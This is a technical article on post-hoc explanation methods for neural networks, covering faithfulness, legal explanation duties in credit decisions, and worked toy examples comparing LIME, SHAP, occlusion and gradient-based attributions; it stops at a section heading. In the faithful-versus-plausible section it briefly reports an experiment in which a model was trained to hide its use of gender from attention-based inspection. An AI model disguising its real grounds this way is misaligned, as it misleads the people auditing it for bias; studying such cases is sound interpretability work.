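# Post-hoc explanations of neural networks: local approximation, faithfulness and the limits set by shared parameters

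## What a post-hoc explanation is, and what makes one faithful

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a neural network's output, produced after training by a method that the network was not trained to support. Most of these explanations give each part of the input, such as a word, a patch of an image or an entry on a form, a score for how much it contributed to the output. People want them where outputs have consequences for someone, as in lending, medicine and criminal justice. An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what the network relied on. Much of the research is about how often explanations are unfaithful, and why.

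In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, the firm sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score and the information she received showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment that led to the refusal, and the Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that the firm's account was contrary to the facts. The case is described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's judgment on what the firm owed her.

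The Court of Justice held that a person in her position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that demand, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The judgment does not identify the type of model, which may not have been a neural network. Explaining a neural network's result is harder, because the firm itself may not know how the network reached it.

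### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. The numbers that the inner units compute are called activations, and they change with the input.

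In an invented example, a lender scores loan applicants with a neural network that has two inputs, monthly income *m* and monthly debt repayments *d*, both in thousands of euros. The network has one inner unit, *h* = max(0, 2*d* − *m*), and outputs the score *s* = *m* − 3*h*. The lender approves anyone who scores 2 or more. An applicant with an income of 3 and repayments of 2 gets *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so the lender refuses the loan. An applicant with an income of 5 and the same repayments gets *h* = 0 and *s* = 5, so the lender approves it.

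Repayments decided the first case, because the score would have been 3 without them. In the second case, the score is 5 with or without them. The parameters (2, −1, 1 and −3) are the same in both cases, so reading them doesn't show whether debt affected a given person's score. Finding out requires running the network on that person's data and working out what the score would have been without the debt.

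That takes a minute with four parameters, but large language models have billions, and the same neurons and parameters serve many functions at once (entanglement), so the effect of any one depends on many others. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) points out that a copy of all the weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation that no audience could use.

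A local explanation covers the output for one input, or for that input and its near neighbours. "The first applicant was denied the loan because of her repayments" is a local explanation. A global explanation describes the whole model. For the toy network, it is that repayments lower the score once they exceed half of income. Large networks can rarely be explained so briefly, so much of the work on explanation stays local. LIME fits a simple model around one input, SHAP divides the credit for the output among the input's features, and gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes with each feature.

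A post-hoc explanation is usually an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of the input, or each internal part of the network, contributed to the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, defines an input feature's score as the output for the real input minus the output after replacing that feature with a baseline, a reference value that stands for the feature's absence. For the refused applicant, a baseline of no repayments gives debt a score of 0 − 3 = −3. A baseline of 1.75, which might be the average among all applicants, gives 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. Both scores are correct, but the first compares her with a person who has no debts and the second with a typical applicant, so an attribution without a stated baseline is incomplete.

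American lenders face this choice when they refuse credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices, accepts two ways of picking the reasons for a refusal by a credit scoring system. A lender may list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. The two averages can differ, so two lenders with the same scoring system could follow the rules and still give the same applicant different reasons.

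The alternative to explaining a network afterwards is to train it so that specified explanations are part of the computation that produces its output. Such a model is called inherently interpretable, a label for which Madsen and colleagues set five conditions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words more than others. Researchers had taken attention weights for a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflected what the model relied on.

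### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that much earlier work had conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. It can have either property without the other. For example, a company could train a separate program on explanations written by people and have it write a fluent paragraph about each of a model's decisions. The paragraphs would be plausible, but nothing would make them reflect how the model reached those decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes gives the model's real grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

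Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not show whether it is faithful, because they do not know how the model works and can only compare the explanation with their own idea of a good reason. Their approval would be some evidence of faithfulness if we already knew that the model reasons much as people do, but that is usually in doubt.

Measuring whether explanations improve people's work does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, and they make better decisions because the highlights indicate when the model is right. But they learn nothing about why it answers as it does.

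An explanation that looks wrong is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into good and bad, and the explanation highlights "the" and "a" but not "awesome". Lyu and colleagues note that the explanation may be unfaithful, or it may be faithful to a model that has picked up a quirk of its training data. In the second case, a developer who rejected the explanation for looking odd would discard evidence of a fault in the model. A model can also be deliberately trained to produce a falsely reassuring explanation. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions, so anyone who checked the attention weights would have thought it unbiased.

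US lending rules favor faithfulness. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, for example "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied the rule to complex algorithms. A note in that circular warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for more opaque models. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's reference page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The requirement to disclose actual reasons remains in the commentary.

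An explanation simpler than the model can't be perfectly faithful. It leaves something out, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs, and critics can always find such a case if they look hard enough. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to stop collecting counterexamples and instead measure how faithful a method is to a given model on a given task, or for a given region of inputs.

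### Agreement and validity

The definition "accurately represents how the model reached its output" is still too loose to test, so Madsen and colleagues replace it with two conditions. Both depend on a stated tolerance ξ and a stated family of interventions, which are deliberate changes to the input or to the network's internal parts.

The first condition is agreement. The change in output that the scores predict for an intervention must differ from the actual change by no more than ξ. The second condition is validity. The interventions must produce inputs or internal states of a kind that occurred in the model's training or that its developers explicitly prepared it for.

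In the toy network, either condition can fail while the other holds. Near the refused applicant's inputs, each extra thousand of repayments lowers the score by 6, so an explanation based on that slope predicts that cutting her repayments from 2 to zero would raise the score by 12. The score actually rises by only 3, because the inner unit reaches zero once repayments fall to 1.5, and further reductions have no effect. If many people in the training data had no debts, the intervention is valid and only agreement fails.

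Suppose we now measure the importance of her income by setting it to zero. The score drops from 0 to −12, so income gets an attribution of 12. Agreement is exact because the attribution is the measured result of the intervention. But if nobody in the training data earned less than 1, the −12 comes from a region where training never corrected the network's output. The attribution then lacks validity, because it is poor evidence of how the network treats the incomes of real applicants. Developers can avoid this problem in language models by training them on texts in which a special mask token replaces some of the words. A masked word can then serve as a baseline for the model because masked words appeared in its training data.

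Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions to sort existing methods. They argue that gradient methods fall short on agreement because a slope need not match the effect of a large change, and that methods that swap inputs for arbitrary reference values fall short on validity. They accept that each method can succeed in principle, but object that standard training doesn't guarantee it. This is a weaker claim than saying the explanations are generally false.

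Under this definition, any attribution passes on agreement if ξ is large enough, and almost any method looks good if the family of interventions is narrow enough, so "faithful" means little unless both are stated. The validity condition also excludes some useful questions. A security tester may want to know how a network treats inputs unlike anything in its training, but even an exact answer would count as unfaithful here. Guide Labs builds models designed to satisfy the definition, which is a reason to examine what the definition leaves out.

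An explanation that correctly predicts how a model responds to input changes may also still misdescribe the mechanism. Lyu and colleagues argue against the assumption that equal behaviour means equal reasoning with the example of two programs that sort every list identically but use quite different procedures. We can't tell which procedure is running by changing the input list and observing the output. Interventions on a model's internal parts, which the definition of Madsen and colleagues also allows, can bring us closer to identifying the mechanism.

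### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The woman in Austria needed an explanation of the model. If her application failed because of her car's age, she needed to know that, whether or not old cars predict unpaid bills. Doctors and scientists often also want to know how a disease or other process works. A faithful explanation of a model doesn't tell them this, and Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that it never could on its own, however accurate the model and however faithful the explanation.

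In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks predicted well on X-rays held back from training. Maps of the influential regions highlighted some of the lung, but also the image edges and the laterality markers, the small letters that show left and right. The maps were faithful about the markers, since swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so incidental marks of the source predicted the diagnosis. At new hospitals they no longer did, and the networks lost about half of their performance. The maps highlighted the markers and the lung in the same way, so seeing that the markers were irrelevant to the disease required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

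Testing at new hospitals revealed that coincidence, but it cannot reveal every one. Suppose that sick patients lie differently on the table in every hospital anyone can test. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on signs of disease then make identical predictions on all the available data, so no validation score distinguishes them. More hospitals would help only if posture didn't track disease in one of them. An image of a single sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would distinguish the models, but researchers would have to create that image or find a ward that positions everybody alike. Either step takes prior knowledge of the disease or the ward. A faithful explanation would at least list posture among the features the model uses, which might make a radiologist suspicious, though that suspicion would draw on the radiologist's own training.

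Oh and Jin then remove the coincidence by imagining a model that is right about every possible input. Its steps may still differ from nature's, just as the two sorting programs' steps differ from each other, and a faithful account of those steps would then describe only the model. Researchers could force the model to share a known causal structure, but they would have supplied that structure themselves. A scientist who knows only that the model is accurate and the explanation is faithful cannot tell whether the model works as nature does.

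*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more favourable to post-hoc explanations. It argues that people learn from scientific models even though these also simplify, so an approximate explanation can give real insight if its users know where it departs from the model and validate it. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses explanations for being approximate, but it does not answer Oh and Jin, whose objection would apply even to an exact explanation. The two positions are still fairly close in practice, because Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses, provided that theory or experiment from outside the model supports them.

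## How local explanation methods work

A local explanation method scores the features of an input either by running the model on altered copies of it or by measuring how steeply the output changes at that input. Different methods can give different scores for the same output, and two models small enough to work through by hand show why.

Each model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1. The "both needed" model outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the "either suffices" model outputs min(1, x₁ + x₂). If x₁ is a smoke reading and x₂ is a heat reading, the first model is like a fire alarm that sounds only when there is both smoke and heat, while the second is like one that needs only smoke or heat.

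| Input | Both needed | Either suffices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Both alarms go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, but for different reasons.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model. The steps are:

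1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make altered copies by switching off random parts, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which parts are present, using only a few parts.

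The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here f is the original model, x is the input, z is an altered copy of x, and z′ marks each part of the input as on (1) or off (0) in z. D is a distance, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Ω penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it to rule out any g with more than K non-zero coefficients. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so LIME picks K parts with Lasso, a type of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

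The LIME paper gives the example of a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Its 94% accuracy on held-out posts did not reveal that it relied on words unrelated to either topic. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

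For the alarms, the only possible copies are the four corners in the table. If all four get equal weight, the coefficient of smoke is the average output with smoke minus the average output without it. This is (0 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for the both-needed alarm and (1 + 1)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for the either-suffices alarm. Heat also gets 0.5 in both. The fits differ only in their intercepts, −0.25 and 0.25, which LIME's users don't normally look at. (Without an intercept, both coefficients would be 1/3 for the both-needed alarm and 2/3 for the either-suffices alarm.) A score of 0.5 means that smoke raises the output by 0.5 on average over the cases with and without heat, although in each single case it raises the output by either 0 or 1. Each linear model is off by 0.25 at every corner.

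Equal weights correspond to a very wide neighbourhood. Suppose instead that D² is the number of features switched off, and write p for exp(−1/σ²). A copy with one feature off then has weight p, and the copy with both off has weight p². The coefficients become 1/(1 + p) for the both-needed alarm and p/(1 + p) for the either-suffices alarm. With σ = 2 they are 0.56 and 0.44, with σ = 1 they are 0.73 and 0.27, and with σ = 0.5 they are 0.98 and 0.02. So LIME can distinguish the alarms if the neighbourhood is narrow, but it doesn't determine σ, and the coefficients at each width are correct for the weighting that width sets.

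The width can also make an explanation wrong. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived what LIME returns for tables of numbers when the original model is linear, which should be the easiest case. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's true slope for that feature, and features that the model ignores get roughly zero, but the constant of proportionality differs between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that it ignores, LIME with a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. With a width of 0.53, x₂ got a coefficient of zero, so a user would have concluded that the model ignored it.

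Before fitting its linear model, LIME sorts each feature's values into bins and records only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the input. In this analysis, a feature's coefficient equals its true slope times the difference between the weighted average value inside that bin and the weighted average outside it. The width of the weighting kernel affects both averages. At certain widths they are equal, which makes the coefficient zero even when the true slope is not.

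Garreau and von Luxburg gave more weight to samples closer to the input, whereas LIME's software by default weights samples by how many features fall outside the input's bins. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the default version, which uses four bins per feature and a neighbourhood width of √(0.75d) for d features. A sample with every feature outside the input's bins then has a weight of exp(−2/3), about 0.51, whatever the number of features. The least similar samples therefore count about half as much as the most similar ones, so the weighting is barely local. The follow-up shows that in a wide neighbourhood a feature's coefficient is proportional to the model's average output when that feature is in the input's bin minus its average output overall.

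According to the follow-up, the default width is still a sensible choice because narrower neighbourhoods behave worse. As the width goes to zero, so do all the coefficients. At intermediate widths some coefficients change sign, as one did for a model trained on wine data. The number of bins also affects the coefficients. For an input in the middle of a feature's range, using five bins instead of four can make that feature's coefficient zero however much the feature matters, because the average in the middle bin matches the average of the others. Two inputs that fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model treats them differently.

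Sampling noise is another weakness, because LIME draws its copies at random and two runs can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. *GLIME* (2023) derives a number of samples that guarantees a stable result when each part has an even chance of being on or off. For d parts, that number includes a factor of 2 to the power 4d, which grows 16-fold with each extra part and exceeds 10²⁴ for 20 parts. That many samples is sufficient but not necessary, so LIME may well give stable results with far fewer. Still, a typical copy has half its parts off, so in a narrow neighbourhood nearly all the copies have almost no weight and the fit depends on the few others. Users can check for instability by running LIME several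 times.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features. SHAP starts with every feature missing and adds them one at a time, recording how much the output changes as each arrives. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders of arrival:

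φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Two features, smoke and heat, can be added in two orders. If missing features take the baseline value of 0, smoke adds 0 to the both-needed alarm when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its score is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In the either-suffices alarm, it adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which also averages to 0.5. Heat gets the same scores. The two alarms differ only in which order gives smoke the credit, and SHAP averages over the orders. The 0.5 is therefore a fair share of the credit rather than the effect of any particular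 change, so it doesn't show whether clearing the smoke would have stopped the alarm.

A feature's SHAP score doesn't generally show how much the prediction would change if that feature took its average value. Users can easily miss this because the scores are in the units of the output. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that many consider SHAP the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. In their example, the average patient has a 10% risk and one patient has a 15% risk, which SHAP might break down into +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for medication. With average blood pressure, this patient's predicted risk would be 11% if the model simply adds up separate effects, but not necessarily otherwise.

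Lundberg and Lee argue that SHAP is the only additive scoring method with three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores, plus a base value, add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a missing feature gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score doesn't fall. The proof adapts a theorem Young published in 1985. It applies only once v, the function that assigns a value to each subset of features, is fixed, and people can reasonably disagree about which v to use.

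The difficulty is that most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP has to average over values that the feature might have had. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, set out the two usual ways of doing this:

- Conditional (or "observational"): v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], the average output over cases that match the known features.
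- Marginal (or "interventional"): v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], the average output when the missing features take values from the whole population, whether or not these go with the known features.

Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and that in the data the two are always equal, half the time 0 and half the time 1. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above the average, and the scores divide this 0.5 between the features. In the marginal version, knowing x₂ doesn't change the expected output, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. In the conditional version, knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1 too, so each feature gets 0.25, even though the model never uses x₂. The marginal version avoids this, but only by running the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. The marginal version is better for learning what the model uses, and the conditional version for learning what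 a feature reveals about the output.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average, but they allow it to be computed by assuming that features are independent, which turns it into the marginal average. A further shortcut sets missing features to their average values. Two sets of SHAP values for the same model may therefore not be comparable.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) compared explanations with the correct contributions in models whose outputs were sums of known terms. It measured error as cosine distance, which is 0 for scores in exactly the right proportions. For a neural network trained on Boston housing prices, the error was 0.001 for SHAP, 0.182 for LIME and 0.209 for SHAPR, a conditional version of SHAP. SHAPR isn't designed to recover what each term of the model added, which was the correct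 answer in this test, though Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that it did worse than SHAP. In a further 2,000 artificial models, every method's error grew as the models included more features and more interactions between them. Carmichael and Scheirer expect ordinary neural networks to be even harder to explain, because they contain more interactions than the test models did.

Exact Shapley values need the output for every subset of features, over a million for 20 features. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, instead fits a linear model as LIME does, but with prescribed weights. A copy with k of the M features present gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are missing, so the linear model must be exactly right in those two cases. For the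 alarms, this means the two coefficients must add up to 1, and setting each to 0.5 fits the other two cases best.

### Occlusion

Occlusion is simpler. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and watched how the classifier's output changed. They wanted to know whether the classifier was responding to the object or only to its surroundings. A feature's score is

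f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value).

Removing either smoke or heat would silence the both-needed alarm, so each scores 1 − 0 = 1. The either-suffices alarm would still sound with only one of them, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0 for that alarm.

These scores are poor measures of credit, though. The scores for the both-needed alarm add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1. The zeros for the either-suffices alarm could suggest that it sounded for no reason, although each cause was a backup for the other. Removing one feature at a time can't reveal a backup. Similarly, if an image classifier recognises a dog from either ear, its output may not change when a small square covers one ear. A square large enough to cover both ears would change the output, so the result depends on the size of the square.

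### Gradients and SmoothGrad

A gradient explanation scores each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, at the given input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used these slopes to map the pixels that mattered to an image's classification. One backward pass through the network, which training also uses, gives the slopes for all pixels.

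At (1, 1), the alarm that needs both inputs follows x₁ + x₂ − 1, so both slopes are 1. The alarm that needs only one input has reached its maximum, so both slopes are 0. These slopes match the occlusion results, but they measure the effect of a tiny change in a feature, not of removing it. Removing a feature can change the output by much less than you would expect from the slope, as with the loan applicant's repayments.

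Zeros like those for the alarm that either input can trigger are a common problem called saturation. An important feature can push the output onto a flat stretch, where small changes in that feature don't affect the output.

In images, gradient maps also tend to look like random speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found a likely cause. They changed a photograph so slightly that nobody could see the difference and the classification stayed the same, yet the slopes for a single pixel swung sharply. Most image networks consist of many linear pieces, and the slope jumps wherever two pieces meet. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the input n times and average the gradients:

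(1/n) Σ ∂f/∂x, each measured at x + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little difference.

Because SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input, its scores again depend on a width, here the noise level σ. With σ = 0.2, it gives almost exactly 1 for the both-needed alarm and 0 for the either-suffices alarm. With σ = 1, it gives 0.76 and 0.24, because some noisy copies land where x₁ + x₂ is below 1 and the two alarms' slopes are swapped. Both scores approach 0.5 as σ increases further.

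The noise can also produce impossible inputs. At (1, 1), three in four noisy copies have at least one reading above 1, outside the range of the alarms. *AdaptGrad* (2024) describes the same problem in images, where noise can push pixels out of range. It found noise from this source in almost every SmoothGrad map, at proportions of up to 12.6%.

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for what the network relied on, so they judged the maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. That makes them more plausible, but it isn't evidence that they are more faithful. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the speckled gradient maps might be accurate if the network depended on scattered pixels.

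### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. If an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the outputs differ, they argued, that feature must get a non-zero score, and plain gradients can break this rule. Their method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the slopes on the way:

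IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For the alarms, the line consists of the points (α, α). In the both-needed alarm, the slope for smoke is 0 until α reaches 0.5 and 1 after that, so the integral is 0.5. In the either-suffices alarm, the slope is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the integral is also 0.5. Each score is the part of the total rise that came from increasing that feature along the line. The alarms differ only in where the rise happens, and this doesn't affect the integral.

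The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software can only approximate the integral, and completeness provides a useful check on the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum to within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find a fault in a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a given target. Several atoms of one molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a design flaw that kept the network from combining information about atoms with information about their bonds.

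Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the alarm example but not in general. For the model min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), again with a baseline of zero, x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, since neither feature raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference for one answer "somewhat subjective", but argued that the straight line was the natural path because no other single path always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved four replacements, each showing that Integrated Gradients is the only method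 in some class that satisfies a particular set of axioms, which is a reason to prefer it only if one wants those axioms.

None of these theorems determines the baseline, which can matter more than the choice between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. With a baseline of (0, 0), both methods give every feature of both alarms 0.5. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the features of the both-needed alarm still get 0.5 each, but those of the either-suffices alarm get 0, because that alarm already sounds at the new baseline.

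Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero and no meaningful content, such as a black image. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that if a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, methods that multiply by the pixel values would produce a map in which the ball does not appear.

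### One procedure with different settings

The methods are closely related. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) showed that for smooth models, LIME's score for a patch of an image resembles the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores of its pixels. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular methods each fit a linear model g to the original model f over some neighbourhood of the input, by minimising the average of a loss function, which measures how badly g matches f. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss function.

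Some local explanation methods use squared error, which compares the outputs of f and g. Han and colleagues showed that the gradient methods implicitly minimise a loss that compares their slopes instead. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, and the constant slopes with the smallest total squared distance from the varying slopes of f are their averages. Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood is therefore the same as fitting a linear model to the slopes there.

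The table shows each feature's score when their scheme is applied to the alarms at (1, 1), for a baseline of zero and a small amount of noise. C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds noise instead of switching parts off.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the fit compares | Both needed | Either suffices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | Parts on or off, weighted by closeness | Outputs | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
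| Kernel SHAP | Parts on or off, with Shapley weights | Outputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | One part singled out at a time | Outputs | 1 | 0 |
| C-LIME | Input plus noise | Outputs | About 1 | About 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus noise | Slopes | About 1 | About 0 |
| Plain gradient | Input plus noise that shrinks to nothing | Slopes | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Input scaled by every factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
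| Gradient × input | Input scaled by factors just below 1 | Slopes | 1 | 0 |

The scheme leaves out some well-known methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. Han and colleagues tested the theory for most of the methods it covers. They explained 100 predictions of a network trained on World Health Organization life expectancy data, using both standard software and their own general procedure, and the results nearly matched.

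This accounts for much of the disagreement between methods. The scores of 0.5 and 1 for the both-needed alarm are each right for their own neighbourhood. Han and colleagues also proved a "no-free-lunch theorem", which shows that no explanation can be right for every neighbourhood. Let d be the worst error, over all inputs, of the best available simple model. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least d. This is because the explanation is itself one of the available simple models, so by the definition of d it must be wrong by at least d for some input, and its worst error is therefore at least d in any neighbourhood that includes that input.

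For each alarm, every linear model is off by at least 0.25 somewhere between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The gradient explanation of the both-needed alarm corresponds to the linear model x₁ + x₂ − 1, which matches the alarm exactly near (1, 1) but gives −1 at (0, 0), where the alarm outputs 0.

The theorem shows that it makes little sense to ask which explanation method is best before specifying which changes to the input matter. It doesn't show that local explanations fail near the input, because the neighbourhood where the explanation fails can be far away and of no interest. It also rules nothing out when the original model is linear, since d is then zero.

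Han and colleagues propose choosing an explanation method that recovers the original model whenever that model is simple enough to recover. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, plain gradients and SmoothGrad return the weights w, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients return each weight times its input, w · x. Han and colleagues therefore recommend gradients, SmoothGrad or C-LIME for continuous data. This difference is not a strong reason to prefer those methods, because anyone who knows x can convert one set of numbers into the other. A credit applicant needs w · x to see how much her debts contributed to her score, and w to decide which debt to pay off.

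The argument against switching features on and off is stronger when the data are continuous. The model sin(πx) outputs 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so every method that compares only those two points gives the feature a score of zero, even though the slope at x = 1 is −π.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects how methods score in tests. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method had ranked as least important, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. Methods that switch features off did best when the test replaced these features with zeros, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise.

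### Altered inputs unlike the training data

All of these methods assume that the model's output for an altered input is informative. Suppose that every fire in the training data had both smoke and heat, and every other case had neither. The two alarms would then agree on all the data, so the data would not have favored either one during training. Occlusion might show that the smoke was essential or that it made no difference, but either result would depend entirely on how the model happens to treat heat without smoke. Like the income score in the loan example, the result would satisfy agreement but not validity.

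Local explanation methods often create unrealistic inputs. By default, LIME samples each column of a table independently, so it could pair an age of 20 with 40 years of work experience. The marginal version of SHAP has the same fault. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that Shapley values for images would have it too, because they require images that are part photograph and part baseline. Occlusion puts grey squares into photographs. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant by Zhou and colleagues that fills the square with random pixels instead, which are also rare in photographs.

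The remedies for unrealistic inputs all have drawbacks. The conditional version of SHAP uses only realistic combinations of features, but it can give credit to features that the model ignores. Plain gradients hardly alter the input, but they describe only the effects of tiny changes. Training the model on masked inputs helps, but it has to happen before anyone asks for an explanation.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores depend on the model's behaviour all the way to the baseline, even when the user is asking about small changes to the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, as a result, these scores can be no better than random guessing at answering such questions.

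## What a local explanation can prove about a model

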